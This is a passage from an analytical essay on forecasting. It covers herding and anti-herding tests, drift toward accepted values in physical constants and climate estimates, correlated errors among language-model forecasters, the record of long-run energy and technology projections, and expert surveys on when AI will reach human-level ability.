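Suppose an economist's evidence and the consensus both point to growth of 2 per cent, but a quirk of her model leads her to publish 3. By the next quarter the quirk has gone and she publishes 2. She may never have looked at another forecast, but a test based on revisions will show her moving towards the consensus, as if she were herding. If growth turns out to be about 2, the S-statistic will count her first forecast as anti-herding, because it was above the consensus and too high.

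Clements uses "noise" for any difference between forecasters that doesn't make their forecasts more accurate. It can come from mistakes, from clinging to a personal view of long-run growth, or from giving one's own information the wrong weight. He shows mathematically that noise makes revision tests falsely indicate herding and tests like Bernhardt's falsely indicate anti-herding, and that both false signals grow stronger as noise increases.

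He found this pattern in forecasts of American inflation and growth from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters. About 60 per cent of the inflation forecasters looked like herders in a revision test, but about half looked like anti-herders in a test based on their errors, and more than 80 per cent had an S-statistic above one half. He also adapted Gallo's test so that noise alone would not distort it, and the adapted version rarely showed herding.

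Clements found little good evidence of either behaviour. That conclusion seems right for these data, though some of his forecasters made as few as ten forecasts at a given range, and weak herding would be hard to detect in so short a record. Of the 20 earlier studies of economic and business forecasters he listed, seven reported herding, ten reported anti-herding or deliberately extreme forecasts, two found both and one found neither. The studies used different definitions and tests, so these totals alone can't show which behaviour is more common.

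Tests for herding also conflict in exchange-rate forecasts. *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a European Central Bank working paper by Allayioti and Garratt, examines forecasts for nine currencies between 1995 and 2024. A revision test suggested herding in nearly nine cases out of ten when it compared each forecast with the same month's consensus, which forecasters would not yet have seen. With an older consensus, the figure fell to less than half. But about 77 per cent of forecasters had an S-statistic above one half, which suggests anti-herding.

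Allayioti and Garratt suggest that currency strategists have reasons to make forecasts that stand out, such as attracting clients. This is plausible, but Clements's objection also applies to the S-statistic, so the 77 per cent figure does not show that anyone exaggerated on purpose.

Their other results fit Keynes's account less well. The currency forecasts were further apart at twelve months than at one month, and the spread widened during the 2008 financial crisis. If people fall back on each other's opinions when they know little, their forecasts should move closer together as uncertainty rises. Allayioti and Garratt also tried many measures of uncertainty, and none explained much of the herding or anti-herding. Still, twelve months is short compared with the twenty years in Keynes's copper example, and these forecasters get regular feedback.

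### Careers and conformity

Analysts' careers provide more direct evidence on whether they have a reason to conform. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts, and also for bold forecasts, even after allowing for accuracy. This fits the reputation models, in which a forecaster with no record has the most to lose by departing from the consensus.

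Analysts seem to respond to this. In a 1998 version of the study, Hong and colleagues reported that older analysts strayed further from the consensus than younger ones. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they were experienced, had a good record or worked at a large brokerage firm. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports strong herding among analysts who have just changed employer.

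Some of this herding may be innocent, because a beginner, or someone who has just moved to an unfamiliar firm, may have poorer information than her colleagues and be right to stay close to their forecasts. Herding after a change of employer had no significant effect on accuracy, as one might expect if the analysts had little useful evidence of their own to suppress. The dismissals are harder to explain this way, because Hong and colleagues compared analysts whose forecasts were equally accurate.

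*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* tests for an incentive to herd using changes in the number of analysts who cover a company. In its model, as that number rises, forecasts move closer together if analysts want to match one another and further apart if they want to differ. Mergers between brokerage houses provide a natural experiment because they can change the number of analysts for reasons that have little to do with the company's earnings. The results strongly support an incentive to herd.

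Bernhardt's result doesn't rule out such an incentive. An analyst may feel pressure to conform and still trust her own evidence so much that her published forecast overshoots. Beginners can also herd more than veterans without herding in absolute terms. If beginners had an S-statistic of 0.55 and veterans 0.65, the beginners would stay closer to the consensus, but both groups would still be exaggerating. (These numbers are invented.)

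Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Woojin Kim studied share recommendations for 5,714 firms between 1993 and 2005. According to Emory Business, a publication of Emory University's business school, they found that investors reacted more to recommendations that went against the consensus than to those that moved towards it. Investors may have suspected analysts who moved towards the consensus of copying, or the recommendations that went against it may have offered more new information.

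### The speed of light

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared physicists' measurements of several constants of nature with much more accurate later values. They found that the physicists had generally stated margins of error that were too small. These measurements were not forecasts, but like forecasts they could be checked later.

One of their examples is the speed of light. In 1926 the American physicist Albert Michelson published a figure of 299,796 kilometres per second, close to the modern value of 299,792. But over the next fifteen years physicists published values between roughly 299,768 and 299,778, which agreed to within about 10 kilometres per second but were all at least 14 too low. In 1941 Raymond Birge, who reviewed the measurements, recommended 299,776 with a margin of 4 and wrote that the value had at last settled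 down. By 1950, measurements with microwaves and radar had raised it by about 16.

Physicists' results can drift towards an accepted value without anyone faking anything. A physicist whose result looks wrong will search for faults in the apparatus, correct the ones she finds and perhaps stop when the result looks right. If her first result agrees with the accepted value, she has less reason to search. Faults that push results towards the accepted value are therefore more likely to go uncorrected.

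Robert Millikan's early measurement of the electron's charge was about 0.6 per cent too low because he had used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In a 1974 speech, Richard Feynman said that later results rose only gradually because physicists looked harder for mistakes when they got a number well above Millikan's. Feynman gave no data, and anyone who used the same figure for viscosity would have made the same error without copying Millikan's answer.

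The low values for the speed of light have a similar alternative explanation. Several of the teams used the same kind of electrically controlled shutter, the Kerr cell, so their measurements may have shared the same errors. The historical record doesn't show how much of the error came from the equipment and how much from selective checking. Many physicists now guard against selective checking with blind analysis, in which a computer adds a secret number to the result and the team removes it only after finishing its checks. Blind analysis doesn't correct errors caused by faulty equipment that all the teams use.

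### The climate-sensitivity range

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming of the Earth's surface if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 1979 an American scientific panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The panel had results from two groups of modellers, about 2 °C and about 4 °C, and added a margin of half a degree at each end.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, repeated that range in 1990, 1995 and 2001. It raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007, but went back to 1.5 °C in 2013.

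Jeroen van der Sluijs and three colleagues argued in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998) that the range had survived partly because it was useful. A stable figure helped modellers, other scientists and policymakers work together, and scientists could keep the same numbers while changing their reasons for them. In 1990, for example, the models gave results from 1.9 to 5.2 °C, but the IPCC kept the old range. The meaning of the numbers also changed. Charney's panel had attached no probability to its range, but by 2007 the IPCC gave its own range at least a two-in-three chance of containing the true value.

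The range may have stayed the same because the evidence had not changed much. The models disagreed largely because they treated clouds differently, and decades of work did not settle how clouds respond to warming. Someone who assessed the question afresh in 1995 might well have arrived at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Keynes's idea of weight implies that more evidence does not have to narrow a range. Comparing the IPCC's range with estimates from experts who had never seen the 1979 figures would be a good test for copying, but such experts would have been hard to find by 1990.

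In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C, even though results from the latest models ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. It relied less on those results and combined evidence from recorded warming, ancient climates and the physics of processes such as cloud formation. These kinds of evidence are less likely to share an error than a set of similar models.

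The new range lies entirely within Charney's 1979 range, and its best estimate is the midpoint of that range. If climate scientists did anchor on Charney's figures, those figures were good ones. Van der Sluijs and his colleagues may be right about why the old range lasted, but its persistence does not show that it was wrong.

### Correlated errors among language models

Language models' forecasts can agree closely even when the models cannot copy one another. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. He measured each error as the stated probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

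The errors of any two models were correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, with an average of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, three models with that average correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

Spiro concludes that the models share the same failure modes and act almost like a single forecaster. But the correlation alone doesn't show this, because all three models are scored against the same outcomes. Suppose three people know nothing and answer 50 per cent to every question, give or take an independent random amount of about 10 percentage points. If half the answers turn out to be yes, all three will be far too low on those questions and far too high on the others. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.96, although they share no bias.

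Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors, he says, typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from earlier research rather than the same 568 questions, so the two aren't directly comparable. He also found that all three models overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared bias.

Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data, since the oldest questions were settled in 2019. When Spiro removed the questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence, the average correlation hardly changed, at 0.78. These models are older than the leading systems of 2026, which may behave differently.

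Spiro also checked whether people had begun to copy the models, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The community's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but they had also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that he found no significant influence from the models. The study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, so it could easily have missed some copying.

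The Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy the models. Their combined Brier score on the 568 questions was 0.084, while the best of the three models scored 0.161 (lower is better). Even before ChatGPT appeared, the community's errors varied across topics much as the models' errors did, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models picked up human biases from their training data. That may be true, but the correlation is based on only five topics.

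## How long-run forecasts based on present conditions have turned out

Keynes thought people trust present conditions more than past experience justifies. A forecaster can do this without seeing anyone else's forecast, so it needs to be tested separately from copying. One test is to find old forecasts that assumed conditions at the time would continue, and compare them with what happened.

The result depends on what the forecaster expects to continue. Suppose a quantity rose from 100 to 125 last year, and she wants to predict its value in ten years:

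| What stays the same | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| The level | 125 | 125 |
| The yearly step of 25 | 150 | 375 |
| The yearly growth of 25 per cent | 156 | about 1,164 |

Each of these rules uses the present to predict the future. The last two nearly agree after one year, but after ten years one gives three times as much as the other. She also has to decide how far back to look. If growth averaged only 10 per cent a year over the past decade, extending that rate gives 324, less than she would get by repeating last year's step. Choosing a rule therefore requires a judgement about how the quantity changes, which she can't make from one year's figures alone.

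### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003. The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple rules that extended past frequencies or trends.

Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that the book's "long-term" forecasts mostly covered three to five years, because few of the longer ones had come due. The book therefore doesn't prove that nobody can forecast more than five years ahead, though people sometimes cite it as proof. By 2022 the 25-year questions had answers, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

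Tetlock had put these questions to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, and carry out a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions would secede. Some participants had studied or written about these subjects, and the rest were well-informed generalists.

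Tetlock and colleagues compared the answers with two simple rules. The no-change rule gives every change a probability of zero. The base-rate rule gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change eventually happened. Nobody could have known that share in 1988 or 1997, so the base-rate rule had an unfair advantage. The table gives Brier scores on the yes-or-no scale (lower is better).

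| Forecast | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Base rate | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

In five-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, the no-change rule did as well as the experts, but over 25 years the experts did much better. On average, they gave countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers a 72 per cent chance of doing so, and gave those that did not a 9 per cent chance. Non-experts gave averages of 52 and 13 per cent.

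The experts on borders had no such advantage. They gave an average probability of 37 per cent to the changes that happened within 25 years, while the non-experts gave 41 per cent. One possible reason is that a weapons programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants that specialists can look for, while a border can move after a sudden war. The study did not test this explanation.

The forecasters themselves relied heavily on present conditions. About 65 per cent of their probabilities were zero, partly because the scale went up in steps of ten points and Tetlock had told them to round very small chances down. The proliferation experts did well because they expected most countries to stay as they were and picked out the likely exceptions. One wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, and named South Asia and North Korea as the main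 worries.

The forecasters answered anonymously and spent about a minute on each country, so they had little reason or opportunity to copy each other. Averaging their answers helped most on 25-year forecasts, as one would expect if many of their errors were independent.

This evidence is encouraging, but there isn't much of it. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and the last two count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years. The statistical test of the experts' advantage treated 126 combinations of question and time range as separate results, although the same countries appear repeatedly.

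The scores also depend on luck. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 per cent, and the non-experts put it at 13 per cent. The experts scored better because no war happened. If one had, they would have scored worse than the non-experts, even though their knowledge and reasoning would have been the same.

Even assuming that a risk will stay the same takes some care. If a border has a 10 per cent chance of changing in each five-year period, its chance of changing at some point in 25 years is

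$$1-(1-0.1)^5 = 41\%.$$

Most forecasters who started at 10 per cent or more gave lower long-run figures than this formula implies. They may have stuck too closely to their first answers. But 10 per cent of the borders on Tetlock's list changed within five years and only 23 per cent within 25, so applying the formula to the whole list would have overestimated the long-run figure. The formula can give too high a figure for a group even if each country's risk is constant, because the riskiest countries tend to change first.

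### American energy use in 2000

For several decades before 1973, American energy use rose in step with the economy. The last official forecast before that year's oil embargo assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6 per cent a year and reach 201 exajoules in 2000. The actual figure was 103, according to *What Can History Teach Us?*, a review of long-term energy forecasts (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002).

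Working backwards from 201 at 3.6 per cent a year gives about 72 exajoules in 1971. A forecaster starting from there could have used any of the three rules:

| What stays the same | Forecast for 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The level | 72 | 30% too low |
| The yearly step | 145 | 40% too high |
| The yearly growth rate | 201 | 95% too high |

The no-change rule comes closest, even though energy use grew by about 1.2 per cent a year. This is partly luck, since growth happened to slow down. But luck doesn't fully explain the size of the errors, because a small mistake about a growth rate compounds into a large forecast error over 29 years.

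Unofficial forecasts were also too high. When Craig and colleagues added the actual figure to a government chart of dozens of forecasts from the 1970s, it fell at the very bottom. Almost every forecaster had considered a figure that low implausible. They may have copied each other, but they had also all lived through the same decades of growth, and the effects of the two can't be separated using the chart alone.

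Forecasters adjusted slowly when the growth stopped. In 1975 one of the people who made the official forecast lowered it from 201 to 172, less than a third of the way to the eventual result. The small revision may have reflected too much faith in the old trend, or it may have been reasonable caution, since two years of data after an embargo might have shown only a temporary interruption.

More elaborate models had the same problem. In 1979 the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson forecast energy use of 168 exajoules for 2000, which was too high even though the oil and electricity prices they assumed turned out about right. Their model used past data to estimate how people responded to prices and incomes, and assumed they would keep responding the same way. It made little allowance for new technology that let people do the same things with less energy.

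Some trends have obvious limits. In the 1960s the engineer Chauncey Starr noticed that the share of American energy used to make electricity had grown by 2.6 per cent a year for decades. If that growth had continued, the share would have reached 50 per cent in 2000 and 100 per cent in about 2027. The actual share in 2000 was 33 per cent.

Analysts who looked at what people used energy for could sometimes foresee limits to growth in demand. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission noted that nearly every home in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, so demand from new installations could not grow much further. It correctly predicted that growth in electricity use would slow. The argument was good but not certain, because people might still have built bigger houses or cooled them more.

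A forecast can also be right by accident. In 1963 the research institute Resources for the Future forecast energy use in 1980 almost exactly. It had assumed steady growth, but actual growth was faster than that in the 1960s and much slower after the 1973 oil embargo, and the two errors cancelled out. Someone who checked only the 1980 figure would have trusted the method, but the institute's middle forecast for 2000, 141 exajoules, was more than a third too high.

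### The falling cost of solar power

Many energy modellers expected too little change in solar power. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent a year, and every projection was below 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year.

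Over ten years these rates lead to very different costs. A system that cost 100 in 2010 would have cost 77 in 2020 at the average projected rate and at least 54 at the fastest projected rate, but it actually cost about 20.

Many of these figures were estimates of what would happen under a given climate policy, rather than predictions. The 2,905 model runs also came from just nine teams, so they don't represent 2,905 separate opinions. But even the projections that assumed strong climate policies and rapid innovation gave costs that were much too high.

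This is partly because many of the models set a minimum cost for solar power and a limit on how fast it could be built. Without these constraints, the models might have projected impossibly fast installation. But modellers had little evidence for where to set them, and actual costs repeatedly fell below the minimums. Because many teams shared these assumptions, their close agreement is a poor guide to how certain the answer was.

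A simpler rule did better. Wright's law relates the cost of a technology to the total amount that people have ever produced:

$$C = C_0\,x^{-b}.$$

Here $C_0$ is the starting cost, $x$ is cumulative production as a multiple of its starting value, and $b$ measures how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production reduces the cost by the same fraction. If that fraction is 20 per cent and cumulative production doubles five times in a decade, the cost falls from 100 to 33. If it doubles only twice, the cost falls to 64.

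Under another rule, a general form of Moore's law, the cost falls by the same percentage every year, regardless of production. Both rules give the same forecasts as long as cumulative production grows at a steady rate. They differ when growth slows, because Wright's law then predicts that the cost will fall more slowly.

In 2010 a forecaster published a prediction of solar costs in 2020 based on Wright's law. Way and colleagues report that it was far more accurate than any projection from the energy models or the International Energy Agency. This is a good result because the prediction was made in advance, but it is only one forecast.

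Earlier researchers had backtested the method more widely. They chose a past date, used only the data available then, and forecast a technology's costs up to 20 years ahead. They made about 6,000 forecasts across 50 technologies. At every time horizon, the errors were about as large as the method had predicted.

Those forecasts overlap heavily because each technology appears many times with a different starting date. Technologies that failed early may also have left no cost record to test. Way and colleagues ran a similar test on solar power, wind power and batteries, and most of the later costs fell inside the method's 95 per cent ranges. But they gave the method the actual production figures for later years, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

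Production is hard to predict because it usually follows an S-curve, growing rapidly at first and then levelling off as the market fills up. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves, so a forecaster can't rely on a fitted curve to predict when growth will slow.

Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies, unlike those of solar power, have stayed roughly constant. Coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, and equipment for capturing carbon dioxide has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. The no-change rule works well for these technologies, but for solar power, wind power and batteries, a forecaster does better to assume that the rate of improvement will continue.

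### How wide the range should be

Extending a trend gives a single figure, but a forecaster also needs to know how far off it may be. Suppose that the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus an independent random shock with standard deviation $K$. If she estimates the trend from $m$ years of data and forecasts $\tau$ years ahead, the variance of her error is

$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

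The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from her error in estimating the trend. With 20 years of data and yearly shocks of about 10 per cent ($K=0.1$), the standard deviation is 0.25 at five years and 0.63 at twenty. So the actual cost at twenty years could easily be nearly double her forecast or about half of it.

The second term grows with the square of the distance, so a short record is a serious problem for long-run forecasts. If she has three years of data and forecasts ten years ahead, the shocks contribute 10 to the bracket and the trend estimate contributes 33. Most of her uncertainty then comes from not knowing the present trend, even if that trend stays the same.

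### Today's oil price and the futures market

A futures contract fixes a price now for something the seller will deliver later. A forecaster who uses the futures price of oil for delivery next June as her prediction for that month is trusting existing opinion, which is Keynes's second technique. If she predicts that the price will be the same as today's, she is using his first.

Alquist and Kilian (2010) compared ways of forecasting the price of crude oil between 1991 and 2007, from one month to a year ahead. Assuming that the price would stay the same tended to be more accurate than using the futures price, and much more accurate than the forecasts of professionals in surveys.

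Later work weakens this result. Pak (2018), in *Predicting crude oil prices*, closely reproduced the original figures, but the comparison between the two methods changed when he added more recent data. Ellwanger and Snudden (2023), in *Futures Prices are Useful Predictors of the Spot Price of Crude Oil*, concluded that futures do significantly better than monthly no-change forecasts, and found that futures for more distant dates had become better predictors since the mid-2000s.

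The comparison also depends on which prices researchers use. If oil rises steadily from 50 to 60 during a month, its average price is 55, but someone forecasting on the last day knows that it now costs 60. Even a no-change forecast can therefore be out of date from the start if it uses the monthly average. When Ellwanger and Snudden used end-of-month futures prices instead of monthly averages, the forecasts became much more accurate.

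Futures prices also reflect more than traders' predictions. An oil producer may agree to sell next year's oil for $58 a barrel while expecting the market price to be $60, because he values knowing the price in advance. So a futures price that turns out too low doesn't necessarily mean that traders misjudged the market.

Way and colleagues regard a random walk, in which today's price is the best single guess for any later date, as a useful approximation of fossil-fuel prices for about a decade. After that, prices tend to return towards their long-run average. The inflation-adjusted prices of fossil fuels, and of minerals in general, have had no clear long-run trend.

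The mining planner who used the 1937 copper price as his forecast for 1957 therefore made a defensible choice, if he allowed for inflation. If the 1937 price was unusually high or low, the average of the past few decades might have been a better guess. Either forecast would still have needed a wide range around it.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

These results come from an unusual minority of long-run forecasts. In 2019 Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, looked for collections of forecasts covering ten years or more, and commissioned a new study, to find out how accurate such forecasts had been. He concluded that he could learn very little from most of the material.

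Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 read, "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", but didn't specify how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. A forecast from 1980 said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but working out the actual number from the available sources took some guesswork, and people can disagree about where a city ends.

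Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, which makes their records hard to judge. A forecaster who gets half of their predictions right has done well if they were 50 per cent sure of each, but poorly if they were 90 per cent sure.

Even an accurate forecast may not show much skill. In 1980 forecasters predicted that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, and it reached about 6.1 billion. Their forecast implied growth of about 1.8 per cent a year, close to the rate at the time, so extending the trend would have been about as accurate. Muehlhauser found that most studies did not compare forecasts with a simple method like this.

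Without a fair sample of past forecasts, people argue from examples. Muehlhauser notes that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list predictions that came true, while sceptics list embarrassing failures. In *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling*, Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) complain that forecasters rarely go back to see how their earlier work turned out.

The same problem affects the cases in this section. The solar projections are famous because they expected far too little progress. Forecasters have also expected too much, as with nuclear power, whose costs did not fall as the US Atomic Energy Commission had predicted in 1962. A list of surprises would include both mistakes but leave out the technologies that stayed as expensive as expected.

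The choice of questions can also change a rule's score. Nine of Tetlock's 40 border questions ended in a change within 25 years, so the no-change rule scored 0.23. If he had added 160 questions about quiet borders, such as Norway's, and none of those borders had changed, the score would have improved to 0.045, even though history would have been the same. Tetlock and colleagues avoided such easy cases, but admit that they also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

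### When the present is a good guide

A forecast of no change works best for things that rarely change, such as borders, or that move up and down without a lasting trend, such as mineral prices. A forecaster can improve on it by looking for exceptions, as the proliferation experts did.

Forecasts based on present conditions work badly for anything that compounds. Solar power production has grown by an average of 44 per cent a year for three decades. At that rate, production becomes about 38 times as large in ten years. A forecaster who assumes it will rise each year by the same amount as in the latest year will expect it to become only about four times as large, and one who assumes no change will be further off.

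The hardest problem is knowing when a steady process will stop. Neither a backtest nor a properly calculated range solves it. The rule that energy use grows with the economy would have passed a backtest in 1972. For the range, suppose a forecaster in 1971 had 20 years of data and yearly shocks to energy use were about 3 per cent. By the formula above, the standard deviation of her 29-year forecast would have been 0.25, and the actual result would have been more than two and a half standard deviations below her forecast. She would have given a result that low less than a 1 per cent chance. The formula assumes that the trend stays constant, but the trend changed after 1973.

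Looking for reasons why a trend might end is sensible, and it worked for air conditioning in Sacramento, where forecasters could count the homes that already had it. Solar modellers also thought they had reasons to expect a limit, but nobody had measured the lowest possible cost of a solar panel, and the cost floors they assumed were wrong. Forecasters who extend recent trends in AI capability face the same difficulty, often with only a few years of data.

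## Expert surveys and forecasting panels on AI

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when machines will do all human work as well as people do. But researchers can study how much forecasters agree, how they revise their forecasts, and how accurate they have been on smaller questions that now have answers.

### "About twenty years away"

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 published predictions about AI, going back to 1950, and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it about 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates. Others turned these findings into the claim that experts always say AI is about 20 years away. If that were true, the 20-year figure would look a lot like one of Keynes's conventions.

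Most of the dates fell outside that range, so the evidence doesn't support the word "always". The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, noticed that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column about how people reached their predictions, and they acknowledged the error. The collection also contained only dates that people had chosen to publish, and someone who thinks AI is 200 years away has little reason to write an article about it.

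A date that keeps receding isn't necessarily a sign of bad reasoning either. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of human-level AI arriving is the same every year, and that it is as likely as not to arrive within 20 years. The yearly chance is then

$$1-0.5^{1/20} = 3.4\%.$$

If ten years pass without it and she learns nothing else, she should again say "20 years". She should change her answer only if those ten years have given her a reason to change the 3.4 per cent.

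Surveys avoid part of the publication problem because they ask everyone in a chosen group, including people who would never have volunteered a date. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, which was roughly 30 to 40 years away rather than 20.

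### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run the largest series of such surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. The first two surveys covered two of these venues, and the later ones covered six. According to the group's *FAQ* on its methods, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be especially likely to reply. The group also pays respondents.

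AI Impacts received 738 replies to its 2022 survey, from 17 per cent of those contacted, and 2,778 replies in 2023, from 15 per cent. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, says that the group invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

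The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone has adopted it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. A second question is about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reach a 50 per cent chance:

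| Survey | All tasks | Years away | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

(AI Impacts first gave the 2022 date as 2059. Small changes to its code and data cleaning moved it by a year.)

The predicted wait for all tasks has shrunk since 2016. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) pointed out that the predicted year hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, so the wait shortened as time passed. After that, the year itself moved much earlier. The 2042 figure is back within the range Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave more than a decade earlier, although the two surveys asked different people and used different definitions.

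To get these years, AI Impacts asks each person for three pairs of dates and probabilities, and fits a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ for the chance that the milestone has arrived by year $t$. It then averages the curves:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t).$$

The published date is the year when $\bar F$ reaches 50 per cent, which may not be a date that many respondents would give themselves. In an extreme case, 51 out of 100 researchers are certain of 2035 and the other 49 are certain of 2085. The combined forecast is 2035, but it becomes 2085 if two of the 51 switch to 2085.

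When a forecast curve is nearly flat, a small change in opinion can move the date at which it reaches 50 per cent by many years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in the 2023 survey the average chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks rose from 10 per cent by 2027 to 50 per cent by 2047, or two percentage points a year. The average chance that all occupations could be automated rose from 10 per cent by 2037 to 50 per cent by 2116, or half a point a year. At those rates, a five-point change in average opinion moves the tasks date by two or three years and the occupations date by about ten. The 48-year drop in the occupations date between 2022 and 2023 therefore reflects a smaller change in opinion than its size suggests.

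### The gap between tasks and occupations

The forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task in 2023, and 56 years later in 2024. The two dates should be close, because occupations are made of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation. If anything, the occupations date should come first, since some tasks aren't part of anyone's job.

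AI Impacts randomly assigned the questions within the same pool of researchers, so the gap between the 2047 and 2116 forecasts doesn't come from asking different kinds of people. The gap is also far larger than the 13-year revision between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Anyone who cites 2047 as the experts' opinion needs a reason for choosing it over 2116.

Grace and her colleagues say they do not know the reason. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Before the occupations question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers could be automated, and to name a job that would be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further off than thinking about "every task". In the paper's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that some people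 may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. In 2023, half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group's combined 50 per cent date for all tasks was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. There was a similar gap in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

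These results suggest that some respondents may not have had a date in mind before the survey. A person who has thought carefully about AI and settled on 2045 should give much the same answer however AI Impacts phrases the question. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. Many of the others may have made up a number on the spot, though each could still have done so independently.

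AI Impacts has mostly kept its survey wording the same, which lets it track changes in the answers. The forecast date moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys under both forms of the question, so the changes are more trustworthy than the dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, also from AI Impacts, pools the answers about tasks and occupations and recommends giving a range instead of a single year. On that reading, experts see a 20 per cent chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This range summarises the researchers' answers better than the single year 2047.

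### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a three-year panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do.

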